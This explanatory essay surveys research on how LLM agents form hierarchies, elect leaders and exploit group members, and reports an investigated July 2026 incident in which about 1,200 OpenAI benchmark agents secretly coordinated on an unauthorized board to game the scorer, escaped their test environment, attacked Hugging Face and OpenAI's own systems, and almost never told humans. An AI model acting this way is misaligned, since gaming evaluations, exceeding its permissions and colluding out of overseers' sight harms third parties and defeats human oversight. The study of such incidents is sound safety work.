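Garicano's model may explain why this arrangement was such poor value. It assumes that managers know more than workers and receive only the cases workers can't solve. Here the manager ran on a language model from the same pool as the workers' and reviewed everything. If workers solve 80% of cases themselves and the helping time is 0.25, reviewing every case instead of only the unsolved ones reduces a manager's span from 20 workers to four.

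### When the best-informed agent is outvoted

A hub with the right information is of little use if the other agents don't act on it. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El et al., 2026, presented at ICML) examined teams in which some members knew more than others. Four agents gave their initial opinions, discussed the problem for four rounds and then voted.

Some of the tasks came from research on human teams. In two of them, the agents ranked 15 objects by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea, and in the third they ranked election candidates. One agent received all the expert information. These are the teams' average errors relative to the error of that expert working alone:

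| Task | Team not told who the expert was | Team told who the expert was |
|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 79% higher | 82% higher |
| Survival at sea | 56% higher | 59% higher |
| Student election | 99% higher | 74% higher |

Naming the expert made no reliable difference, since even the change in the election task was within the margin of error, but human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. In the transcripts, other agents often proposed a compromise. For example, when the expert explained why a heating unit should stay low on the Moon list, another agent acknowledged the argument but suggested moving the unit up to eighth place. In two of the three tasks, teams that compromised more did worse and teams that deferred to the expert did better. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert.

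These teams ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are now old. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams that included stronger models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told the best agent for each question | At least one agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
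| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of a team that always picks a correct answer if any member has one. On every benchmark except MATH-500, the ordinary teams were only one or two points behind the best single model, a gap that could easily be chance with 100 questions. Teams told which agent was best for each question beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, so stronger models seem to make some use of expertise when told which agent has it. In a real network they would have to find that out for themselves, and the discussion would still cost several times as much as asking one model.

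An agent may be quick to obey orders and still treat superior knowledge as one opinion among several, so these results may not contradict the idea that language models readily accept authority. The writer in the manager experiment gave in to an instruction to revise, while the agents here bargained with a recognized expert who had only offered a view. He and colleagues' rules avoided this problem by letting only an agent with all the facts post an analysis, which may be one reason their groups benefited from a hub.

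Compromise may also protect a group from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's results barely changed. The researchers suggest that the other agents diluted the saboteur's influence in the same way that teams with an expert diluted the expert's. The teams in this test had no expert, so it is unclear whether agents could learn to follow a reliable member without becoming easier for a saboteur to mislead.

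## How delegated work becomes authority, and when exit limits it

An agent can become a hub because it is useful to the others, and then keep that position after it stops being useful. Writers on human organizations have long studied how the people who coordinate a group end up in charge of it, and whether other members can limit their power by voting or leaving. Researchers have recently looked for similar processes in experiments with language-model agents.

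### Why coordinators are hard to replace

The sociologist Robert Michels argued in 1911 that a few leaders come to control even democratic organizations, a conclusion he summarized as "Who says organization, says oligarchy." His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, to which he had belonged. In the extracts published as *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1970), he explains that thousands of members can't meet whenever a decision comes up, so they delegate decisions to officials. At first they keep the officials under tight control. In the early Italian farm workers' movement, for example, a negotiator needed written authority signed by every member before talking to employers. As the work gets more complicated, the officials learn things the members don't know, and the members can't check their decisions or quickly replace them. Michels considered this indispensability the leaders' main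 source of power.

Leaders can exploit their indispensability by offering to quit. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after disagreeing with party members about a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three of them.

Michels called his conclusion a law, which is probably too strong. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) supports only the weaker claim that professional officials tend to dominate large parties. Among AI agents, this tendency should depend on where a coordinator stores its information. After several hours of assigning work, it has information about which agent is doing what and which approaches have failed. If this information exists only in its context window, the coordinator is hard to replace, but if it is in a shared log, another copy of the same model can read the log and take over.

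Michels wrote about officials whom members had elected, while Jo Freeman, an activist in the American women's movement, wrote about groups that refused to have officials. *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (Freeman, 1972) argued that every lasting group develops a structure, with or without formal rules. Without them, friends who talk to one another between meetings become an informal elite. Freeman did not think such elites were always harmful, but the group can't remove them because it never gave them their power. Similarly, a coordinator in a self-assembling network may gain authority just by sending instructions that other agents follow, in which case they have no appointment to revoke.

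Freeman also wrote that groups without formal structure work well when they have a narrow task, similar members and a lot of communication, and when more than one member can do each job, so nobody is indispensable. Copies of one language model easily meet the conditions of similarity and shared skills. Communication is harder, since the number of exchanges grows quickly with the number of members. Freeman put the limit on group size at about five people, or 10 to 15 if the group consists of overlapping subgroups.

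### Which agents others follow

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, studied how some agents gain more authority than others. They simulated a village of 18 agents, with two six-member families and six agents without relatives. In each of 30 rounds, agents proposed how the members of their community should divide their labor. Each agent then decided for itself, and nobody could enforce a proposal. Ji and colleagues measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals.

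Authority stayed unequal throughout the simulations. Agents that made more proposals had more of it, while agents that talked more or had earned more did not clearly have an advantage. The link with proposals may be partly automatic, because others can't adopt the proposals of an agent that makes none. But the result supports the distinction between prominence and authority, since talking a lot was not enough to gain authority. Ji and colleagues also found that agents that did much of the coordination work did not necessarily gain lasting authority. This fits poorly with Michels's account, in which doing the work makes a leader indispensable, although the simulated work was simple enough that any agent could probably have done it.

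The inequality depended heavily on how the researchers built the agents. Each agent had separate modules for emotion, moral judgment and group identity. Without these modules, average authority fell by 70% for agents running on DeepSeek-V3 and by 39% for those on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The paper lists identical values for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 on four measures, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

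Ji and colleagues conclude that authority went mostly to agents whose social standing was rooted in a family. One of their analyses found a strong family effect when all agents had the same skills, but another analysis of the same model under the same conditions found no significant effect. The evidence about families is therefore weaker than the evidence that proposals lead to authority.

### Voting for a leader

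Members who are unhappy with a leader have two basic options. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. An agent that stops taking a coordinator's tasks uses exit, and one that objects to an instruction uses voice.

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman assumes that members generally lose nothing by exit unless they feel loyal, while voice takes time and effort. But exit conveys less information. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a commentary on his work, notes that an organization may not learn from departures what its members disliked. If three agents leave a coordinator, the cause could be bad instructions, low pay or better work elsewhere.

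Elections are an organized form of voice. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested them in groups of agents that harvested a shared resource. Each run lasted up to six cycles. The resource partly regrew after each cycle, but the run ended if the agents used it up. In most runs, four of the eight agents were candidates with different personas, from altruistic to competitive. Before each harvest, the other four chose among the candidates' policies.

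Across all models and group sizes, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders and lasted 128.6% longer. Compared with groups under a fixed leader, they harvested 16.7% more and lasted 35.5% longer. These averages hide large differences between leaders, as the results for eight GPT-4o agents that were told to be truthful show:

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived (out of 6) |
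|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 |
| Fixed, average of four personas | 167 | 3.8 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |

In this setting, elections worked better than having a leader of unknown character but worse than having a permanent leader who cared about the group. They probably helped mainly by keeping out the worst leaders, since competitive candidates often received no votes.

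The comparison with leaderless groups is less informative because those groups consisted only of neutral agents, while the groups with elections also had candidates that cared about the others and took small harvests. Some of the gain may have come from those candidates' restraint rather than from the election. Choosing the winner at random from the same candidates would separate the two effects.

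Losing candidates remained prominent. Faulkner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how often others mentioned winners and losers or invited them to speak. An earlier version of the paper, presented at ICLR 2026, was titled *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Self-Organizing Leadership*, but "elected" is more accurate than "self-organizing" because the researchers created both the candidates and the election.

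### When elections keep the same leader

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, found that elections seldom replaced a leader. In their game, five agents could contribute tokens to a shared pool that benefited everyone. A manager could fine or reward the others, and the group voted for a manager every five rounds. In groups where all agents ran on the same model, the first elected manager never lost in 27 elections. Mixed groups changed managers in only 4 of 48.

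If five candidates had equal chances, a new manager would win about 80% of elections. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the low turnover to a split opposition. For example, a manager with two of the five votes wins if three challengers get one each. But the members may also have had little reason to change managers, since agents in the mixed groups with elected managers contributed something 99% to 100% of the time. A better test of whether voters can remove a bad leader would start with a manager who treats them badly.

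When the manager received a salary of five tokens per round, agents running on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok models began to offer private deals to win the job, such as rewards in exchange for votes. Claude and Qwen agents already made such offers without a salary and made more with one, while GPT-4o agents never did in this experiment. Agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace in full. Each version of the experiment ran five times, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

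The paper also credits managers with making uncooperative agents cooperate. Grok 3 agents contributed in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. However, agents in the groups with managers could also send messages, and in a separate test without managers, messages raised the rate from 4.5% to 95%. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from communication.

None of these agents could leave their group. If they could, a manager would have to offer them enough to stay, even if they couldn't win a vote.

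### How large a group can be before exit stops protecting its members

Exit requires somewhere else to go. In 1961, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described local government in metropolitan areas as polycentric, meaning that it has many largely independent centers of decision-making. Elinor Ostrom later presented polycentric governance as an alternative to both central state control and pure markets. One reason to have several centers is that different tasks work best at different scales.

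Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, add another: a leader's incentives change as the group grows. In their model, agents can act independently or hand control to another agent, the center. Each group pays a fixed fee per round, which its members share equally, so joining a larger group saves more money. But the center can also exploit members for its own gain. The model has these quantities:

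- *m* is the number of agents in the group, including the center.
- *κ* is the group's fee per round. An independent agent pays all of it.
- *ℓ* is what each member other than the center loses per round by giving up control.
- *d* is what the center takes per round from each member it exploits.
- *L* is the number of rounds before members can leave.
- *δ* is the probability that the game continues after each round.
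- *α* is the probability that an exploited member notices and leaves when it can.

An agent saves money by joining a center that doesn't exploit it if its share of the fee plus the cost of giving up control is no more than the full fee:

κ/m + ℓ ≤ κ, or m ≥ κ / (κ − ℓ)

This sets the minimum size. The maximum depends on whether the center benefits from exploiting a member. If it exploits one member from the start of a period of L rounds, it can expect to gain:

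d + δd + … + δᴸ⁻¹d = d(1 − δᴸ) / (1 − δ)

If the member then leaves, the center's share of the fee rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), an increase of κ/[m(m − 1)] per round. The increase starts only after L rounds, but the model assumes that it lasts for the rest of the game. The center's expected loss is therefore:

αδᴸκ / [m(m − 1)(1 − δ)]

Exploitation doesn't pay if the loss is at least as large as the gain. Canceling the factor 1/(1 − δ) and rearranging gives:

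m(m − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ / [d(1 − δᴸ)]

Only the left side grows with the size of the group. Losing a member raises the center's share of the fee from a third to a half in a group of three, but hardly changes it in a group of 20. So the savings that make large groups attractive also make each member less important to the center.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, d = 0.4, δ = 0.99, L = 5 and α = 1. The minimum is 1/0.4 = 2.5, so a group needs at least three agents. For the maximum, the right side of the last formula is about 48.5. A group of seven passes, because 7 × 6 = 42, but a group of eight does not, because 8 × 7 = 56. With these numbers, the center expects to gain 1.96 by exploiting one member for a full period:

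| Group size | Cost per round for a member that isn't exploited (independent: 1) | Center's expected loss if one member leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 1.70 |
| 14 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

If 30 agents all belong to groups of three to seven, there will be between five (30/7, rounded up) and ten (30/3) centers. A single center for everyone would save the most on fees, but one member's threat to leave would not stop the center from exploiting that member.

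This limit is separate from span of control. A center might have time to supervise 50 agents but have no incentive to treat more than six of them fairly.

The range depends heavily on the rules. If members could leave after every round, groups of up to 16 would pass the test, and two centers would be enough for 30 agents. If they could leave only every 20 rounds, the maximum would be three, so 30 agents would need exactly ten groups. If exploitation led members to leave only a quarter of the time, the maximum would be four. For some values no group size works, because groups large enough to be worth joining are too large for exit to protect their members.

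The formulas give the sizes at which exit can deter exploitation, but they don't predict that agents will form groups of those sizes. Audits, public reputations or members leaving together could also protect larger groups.

### What happened when 30 agents could leave

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested the model in ten simulations, each with 30 GPT-6 Luna agents. In five of them, a randomly chosen agent started as the center of a single group of all 30. In the other five, all agents started out independent and could volunteer to become the first center. Each run had 20 periods of five rounds. Between periods, exploited members had to leave their center, other members could choose to leave, and one volunteer could become a new center.

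A group counted as viable if it had three to seven agents, whether or not its center exploited anyone. At least two viable groups existed in 117 of the 200 periods, and every run had at least one such period. But the groups did not settle at a stable size. Some grew to 14 agents before breaking up, and new ones formed around old or new centers.

| Result | Started in one group | Started independently |
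|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two viable groups | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of agents' time in viable groups | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Rounds in which members were exploited, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centers' share of the gains from delegation | 104.4% | 91.9% |
| Other members' share of the gains | −4.4% | 8.1% |

Having two viable groups is a much weaker condition than having the five to ten that the model requires for every agent to be in one. On average, only seven to nine of the 30 agents were in a viable group at any time. This is partly because the rules allowed at most one new center to appear between periods, so even if every center stayed, there could not be five until the fifth period.

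Gains are how much better off agents were than if they had all been independent. A share above 100% for centers means the other members were worse off, which happened in four of the five runs that started with one group. Members gained in all five runs that started with independent agents. Some of this difference may come from the first period, when a single center could exploit up to 29 members.

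Agents had a reason to keep joining groups despite the exploitation. With these numbers, an exploited member spends 1 + 1/m per round, always more than an independent agent does. But in a group of five, joining is still better on average than staying independent if the center exploits the member in fewer than half of the rounds. In a group of 14, joining is better even if the center exploits the member in up to 82% of rounds. A large group can therefore attract new members even if its center exploits most of them.

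### Why replaceable members weaken exit

The upper limit of seven assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves, but in the simulations centers could recruit other agents and former members could return. Before each later choice, an agent that had left a center had a one-half chance of regaining the option to rejoin it. The researchers added this rule because permanent bans would eventually have left agents with few centers to choose from.

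Quick replacement makes exploitation profitable for the center. If a new member fills the vacancy after one period, the center of a group of three loses 0.78 from the departure and gains 1.96 from the exploitation. The vacancy would have to last at least 14 rounds to make exploitation unprofitable. In a group of seven, it would have to last about 200 rounds, twice the length of an entire run. The exploitation that the simulations show within the supposedly safe range was therefore to be expected and doesn't contradict the formula.

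Real operators may face a stronger form of the same problem. A coordinator that can spawn a new worker whenever one leaves loses little from each departure. Exit has more effect when the worker takes something hard to replace, such as special access or knowledge of a long task.

The game leaves out several things that would affect this result in practice. Exploited members always noticed and always had to leave, which makes exit stronger than it would be if exploitation were hard to detect. But agents could not warn one another, and only the exploited member and its center knew what had happened, so a new recruit could not check a center's record as it might in a registry with reliable ratings.

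The agents were also instructed to maximize their own payoffs, and the prompts used the term "alternative treatment" for exploitation. So the results are better evidence of how models calculate in such a game than of how often they would knowingly harm other agents.

### When many centers behave alike

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish between having many centers and having centers that behave differently. Leaving a bad center helps little if all the others would make the same decision. Suppose each of five centers has a 30% chance of exploiting its members. All five will do so at once 30% of the time if they always make the same choice, but only 0.2% of the time if they decide independently.

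To see how much behavior depends on the model, the researchers gave GPT-6 Sol, a larger model than Luna, the same rules, observations and history that Luna agents had received, but not Luna's decisions. Both models almost always volunteered to be a center, Luna in 96.5% of 4,551 situations and Sol in 99.2%. They differed more in how they used the position. Across 1,988 situations, Luna began exploiting at least one more member in 31.8% and Sol in 41.8%.

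The gap between the models was widest in runs that started with independent agents, at 28.1% for Luna and 44.3% for Sol. Both models exploited more in groups above the size limit, but they also exploited in groups of three to seven, Luna in 20.8% of situations and Sol in 31.5%. When Luna began to exploit, it chose a larger share of the available members than Sol did (82% compared with 74%).

The models' written explanations suggest a reason. In 440 situations, only Sol chose to exploit. An automated topic analysis found that Luna's explanations in these situations mostly concerned the higher fees if members left, while Sol's mostly concerned the chance that others would stay or that new members would replace those who left. Sol's reasoning fits the rules better, because members could return or be replaced. But explanations don't establish what caused a decision. Sol also never faced the consequences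 of its choices, so a network of only Sol agents might develop differently.

Luna and Sol agreed on whether to exploit in 65.7% of the situations, compared with about 53% expected if their choices were unrelated. Using different models for different centers could therefore give members more real choice, although some of the alternatives may be worse. The study doesn't measure how often two copies of Luna would agree. That rate matters more for networks in which every center runs on the same model, as in all ten simulations.

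## Cases of unplanned organization among agents

In the experiments described so far, researchers set the rules under which agents could pool information, elect a manager or join a center. In July 2026, a large group of agents organized itself even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, investigated the incident at OpenAI over six days. They had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, so they could often trace which agent had given work to which, and why the recipient accepted it.

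### How the July 2026 network began

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved as intended, and many agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Between July 8 and 13, about 1,200 agents used a shared message board without permission and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents broke out of their test environment, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

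About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were therefore copies of the same model, but they had different tasks, starting times and limits on how much work they could do before their runs ended.

An agent that named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started the board with a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, but the newer one soon became much more popular. Preferential attachment would have favored the older board, so something else must have outweighed its head start.

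The agents with impossible tasks all wanted a general way to make the automated scorer give them a passing score. Within hours they had worked out the answers it expected, but they believed it would also check how they had found those answers. They started large projects, run by a hierarchy, to get past this check. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

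### How one agent became a coordinator

About ten hours after the board started, a second agent joined with the same task as the founder. It had much more of its budget left, so the founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The successor, whose full name OpenAI redacted, soon complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts" and began to divide up the work. It sent particular agents hundreds of assignments, most of them for projects to fool the scorer.

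The successor received about 10% of all assignments on average, but its share fell from roughly 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11. These figures are uncertain because Wijk and colleagues counted the successor's assignments and the total in different ways.

Agents that took on the successor's assignments often delegated parts of them to others. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, nine had received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Even 15% would be about 180 of the network's 1,200 agents, a large number for one agent to reach. But the figure includes any agents that ignored the work they received, so it is only a rough measure of the successor's authority.

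The successor had the founder's endorsement, the founder's notes and enough budget to keep working after many other agents had stopped. Nobody elected it, and no user or engineer put it in charge. The handover was possible because the founder could write down what it had learned. Michels argued that knowledge makes a coordinator hard to replace, but this founder's knowledge was unusually easy to pass on.

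### Recruiters and sacrifice

Some of the successor's projects needed experiments that could ruin the task of the agent performing them or end its run. The successor often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. This added a level to the hierarchy, because the successor chose the recruiter and the recruiter chose the volunteers.

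For one project, the successor appointed three such agents in turn. Their volunteers produced nothing useful on July 10. Early the next day, about half a dozen agents helped a new volunteer prepare, and its experiment revealed part of the command that ran the scorer.

Recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent, which had earlier written "We should obey collective," weighed its remaining budget against "continuity and fairness" in its reasoning and decided to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it did.

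That sentence is among the clearest signs of authority in the case, but recruiters also gave volunteers a more selfish reason to agree, telling them they had nothing to lose because the scorer would reject their answers anyway. The agents were mistaken about the scorer, so some probably gave up runs that could still have passed.

Agents that thought they could still pass were sometimes less generous. The agent that had proposed one kind of risky experiment called off its own, more ambitious version minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Others took a smaller risk just before finishing, although they expected to gain nothing from it themselves.

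The agents also learned from failures. When one volunteer announced an experiment and never reported back, other agents concluded within about ten minutes that its run had ended for good and told everyone not to repeat the test.

### Owners, holds and vetoes

Hundreds of agents were working on the same files and systems and needed ways to avoid undoing one another's work. They began to name owners for shared files and projects. They also used a "hold" to ask other agents to leave something alone and a "veto" to block a proposed action.

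These norms sometimes worked well. In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, since only the owner was supposed to make changes. It looked up how long an agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the agent and left it in charge of the file.

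In another case, an agent wanted to email a real person to ask for access to data and sought the board's consent. A second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. The veto stopped one harmful action, but the agents were treating the board as the authority on what was allowed. In the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none in which it did.

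Nothing enforced the norms. One agent announced a risky action, allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when no other agent responded in time. Treating silence as consent offers no protection if the deadline passes before others have read the proposal. Agents also complained that others had ignored their holds, and one was about to run files when it discovered that another agent had overwritten them.

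Bad information could spread as easily as good rules. After two waves of restarts, one agent predicted when the next would come and persuaded others to move their plans earlier, but the wave did not come at the predicted time.

Agents copied conventions from one another, but a good idea did not always catch on the first time. On July 9, an agent set up a personal mailbox for replies, and nobody ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent apparently had the same idea independently, because the list of all messages had become too long. Agents sent messages to this mailbox, and others began to set up their own. By the end of July 13, agents had sent about 19,500 messages to mailboxes. The shortage of attention that produced hubs in laboratory groups led these agents to sort their messages by recipient.

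### A new project brings new coordinators

On July 11, the successor lost its central role when most agents moved to a project it had not started. One agent announced a breakthrough in the attack on Hugging Face, a second confirmed it, and a third set up a place to organize the work. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours soon joined.

An agent called JAN183411 made the next breakthrough that afternoon and became one of the main coordinators, assigning other agents to separate "lanes" of work. The successor sent some assignments for the attack but seems to have lost interest when the results did not help its own goals. Its decline resembles the leadership changes among Chen and colleagues' box-pushing agents, whose influence depended on what the task required at the time.

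Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst look for motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Motive | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labor | 25 |
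| Resetting the program their task targeted | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not check these labels in detail. If they are roughly right, direct orders played a part for at most a quarter of the agents. The largest shift of effort in the incident therefore came more from exciting news and a common goal than from a chain of command. The coordinators probably had more influence on what agents did after joining than on whether they joined.

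### When the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time. By early that day, all eleven agents that the AI analyst had identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone, and attack activity dropped sharply.

The network may have declined for reasons other than the loss of its coordinators. It also lost many ordinary members, and the attack had produced little that helped agents fool the scorer, so the survivors had less reason to continue. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an external process ended the runs, but they don't know why so many stopped at once. A better test would compare survivors that had taken assignments from the lost coordinators with survivors that had worked independently. If only the first group slowed down, the loss of coordinators would be the likelier cause.

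The remaining agents were without a leader only briefly. On July 13 they turned to another project, this time against OpenAI's own systems, and an agent called CDA23 became an important coordinator.

### Signed messages

Any agent could post under any name, and on the morning of July 13 one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. CDA23 then announced that future go-aheads would need a cryptographic signature. An agent using the scheme published a public key under its name, so that others could check whether a later message came from whoever had published that key.

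By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. CDA23 sent 90 of these, or 21%. The effective number of signers was about ten, calculated from Wijk and colleagues' counts in the same way as the effective number of assigners. The scheme therefore spread well beyond the coordinator that promoted it, though 19 agents were a small part of the network.

A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that this agent had been the first to use the name or had any right to give orders. The scheme also depended on agents checking signatures, since an agent that didn't check would accept a fake one. At least one agent considered whether to verify a signature, did not, and then reported that it had acted on "signed" authorization.

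### How reliable the account is

Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, because reading all the transcripts themselves would have taken far too long. The model made mistakes that they sometimes noticed only much later, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They warn that it may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were, and they could not rule out deliberate deception.

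The investigators estimate that their transcripts include a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say that any other removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text.

Limited analysis is the larger gap for the study of organization. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for team structures but had little time to use the results. They published no complete delegation graph, so outside researchers cannot calculate how deep the hierarchy was or how much work went through each agent.

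The investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Wijk and colleagues believe that agents reached some milestones that a single agent could not have reached, but by July 13 the agents had not found a general way past the scorer.

### Politics, a tribe or a shared task

*NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA* (Policy Tensor, 2026), a newsletter essay, interprets the case as the birth of a political hierarchy. It calls the result a "Big Man polity", after the anthropological term for a leader who gains influence through persuasion and favors rather than by holding an office. The essay argues that virtually identical agents came to have such different roles through path dependence, because the work that agents had already done shaped what later ones could do.

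Path dependence fits the founder's notes and the spread of mailboxes. But the agents were less equal than Policy Tensor suggests, since the successor had a much larger budget than the founder. The successor also had less power than the essay implies. Even on July 9, other agents sent about 80% of assignments, and the successor did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. Policy Tensor also writes that nobody had trained the agents to accept a self-appointed leader. But one researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had in certain cases included collaboration with other agents, which may have made them more willing to take requests.

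In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) describes the agents as a tribe rather than a swarm. In a swarm, each member reacts to its neighbors, as birds do in a flock. A tribe has shared norms, ideals that members make sacrifices for, and institutions that outlast them. Morris sees these features in the holds and vetoes, the volunteers, and the signed identities.

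This describes the agents' behavior better than "swarm" does, but it is less convincing as an explanation. Morris compares the agents' attempts to tamper with records to how human communities protect their reputations. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer.

A simpler explanation is that the agents were pursuing their tasks. They had the same problem, a solution for one would have helped many, and sharing information took little effort. Nearly all the agents that joined the attack hoped to learn about the scorer. This explanation accounts less well for why some agents took risks for others just before their own runs ended. The cooperation probably came mostly from agents pursuing their tasks, and partly from some willingness to help other agents.

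A small imitation of the incident also suggests that cooperation depends on what agents have to share. In *The agents, they just want to talk*, the blogger snats gave five GPT-5.6 agents a shared folder, a limited supply of tokens and the goal of lasting as long as possible. In one run, the agents first raced to claim tokens from a common pool but later sent one another notes and cooperated. In another, they had to sign their messages and soon began taking tokens from one another. The second group also started with fewer tokens, so signing may not have caused the difference. Only one agent can use a given token, whereas information about a scorer can help all of them. Repeating the July evaluation in a sealed environment with agents whose goals conflict would show how much of the organization depended on a shared problem.

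### Moltbook, a network without shared work

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, has far more members than the July board but much less organization. It opened in January 2026, and agents post, comment and vote on whatever they like. They mostly have no common task to divide, so any structure forms only around which posts and agents get attention.

In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) studied 15,083 accounts active in the first twelve days. The Gini coefficient was 0.60 for posts written but 0.99 for upvotes received, and the top 1% of accounts received 97% of all upvotes. Without that 1%, the coefficient for upvotes was still 0.79.

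Comments were rarely reciprocated, with only about 1% of links running in both directions. None of the 20 leading commenters was among the 20 accounts whose posts attracted the most attention from such commenters. Price and colleagues call the second group "authorities", the standard term for accounts that score high on this measure, although these accounts had no tasks to assign.

Accounts that posted early received far more upvotes. The first quarter of accounts to post averaged 1,692 upvotes and the last quarter 1.9 (the medians were 21 and 1). This looks like preferential attachment, but early accounts also had more time to collect votes and less competition, and their owners may have been more skilled. Many accounts hardly stayed long enough to gain a lasting role, as 46% posted or commented exactly once.

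Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, examined data up to March and treated each discussion as a group. They found that a few agents dominated most groups while the others barely interacted, and that 93.5% of posts received no replies. (In Price and colleagues' sample, about 93% of posts had at least one comment, so the two samples must differ greatly.)

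Lu and colleagues compared Moltbook with five human networks. The average number of groups per member in this table follows from their counts:

| Network | Gini coefficient for links | Average groups per member |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | 0.86 | 20.6 |
| Company email (Enron) | 0.73 | 7.3 |
| Contacts at a conference | 0.37 | 41.9 |
| Scientific coauthors | 0.29 | 3.0 |
| Reddit | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.10 | 1.1 |

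Moltbook is the most unequal of the networks compared, but the comparisons with Stack Overflow and Reddit are nearly meaningless. The average Stack Overflow user in the sample belongs to only 1.1 groups. If links are counted by group and everyone belongs to at least one, the coefficient could not exceed about 0.11, however unequal the site really is. The limit for Reddit is about 0.27. Email is a fairer comparison, and the gap between it and Moltbook is much smaller. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, which covers more than 4 million posts, also finds that activity and popularity on Moltbook are distributed much as they are in human online communities.

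Lu and colleagues attribute the lack of collective behavior to the pattern of interaction and not to the agents' abilities. Their evidence is that 22 language models, placed in fixed arrangements such as a star with one agent at the center, all had the same structural scores. But those scores could hardly have varied, because the researchers had decided which agents talked to each other. Under identical conditions, some models almost never adopted a proposed norm and others almost always did, so the choice of model seems to matter as well.

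### How much of Moltbook was human-driven

People influenced much of the activity on Moltbook, although nobody knows exactly how much. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. A flaw also let people post directly as any agent.

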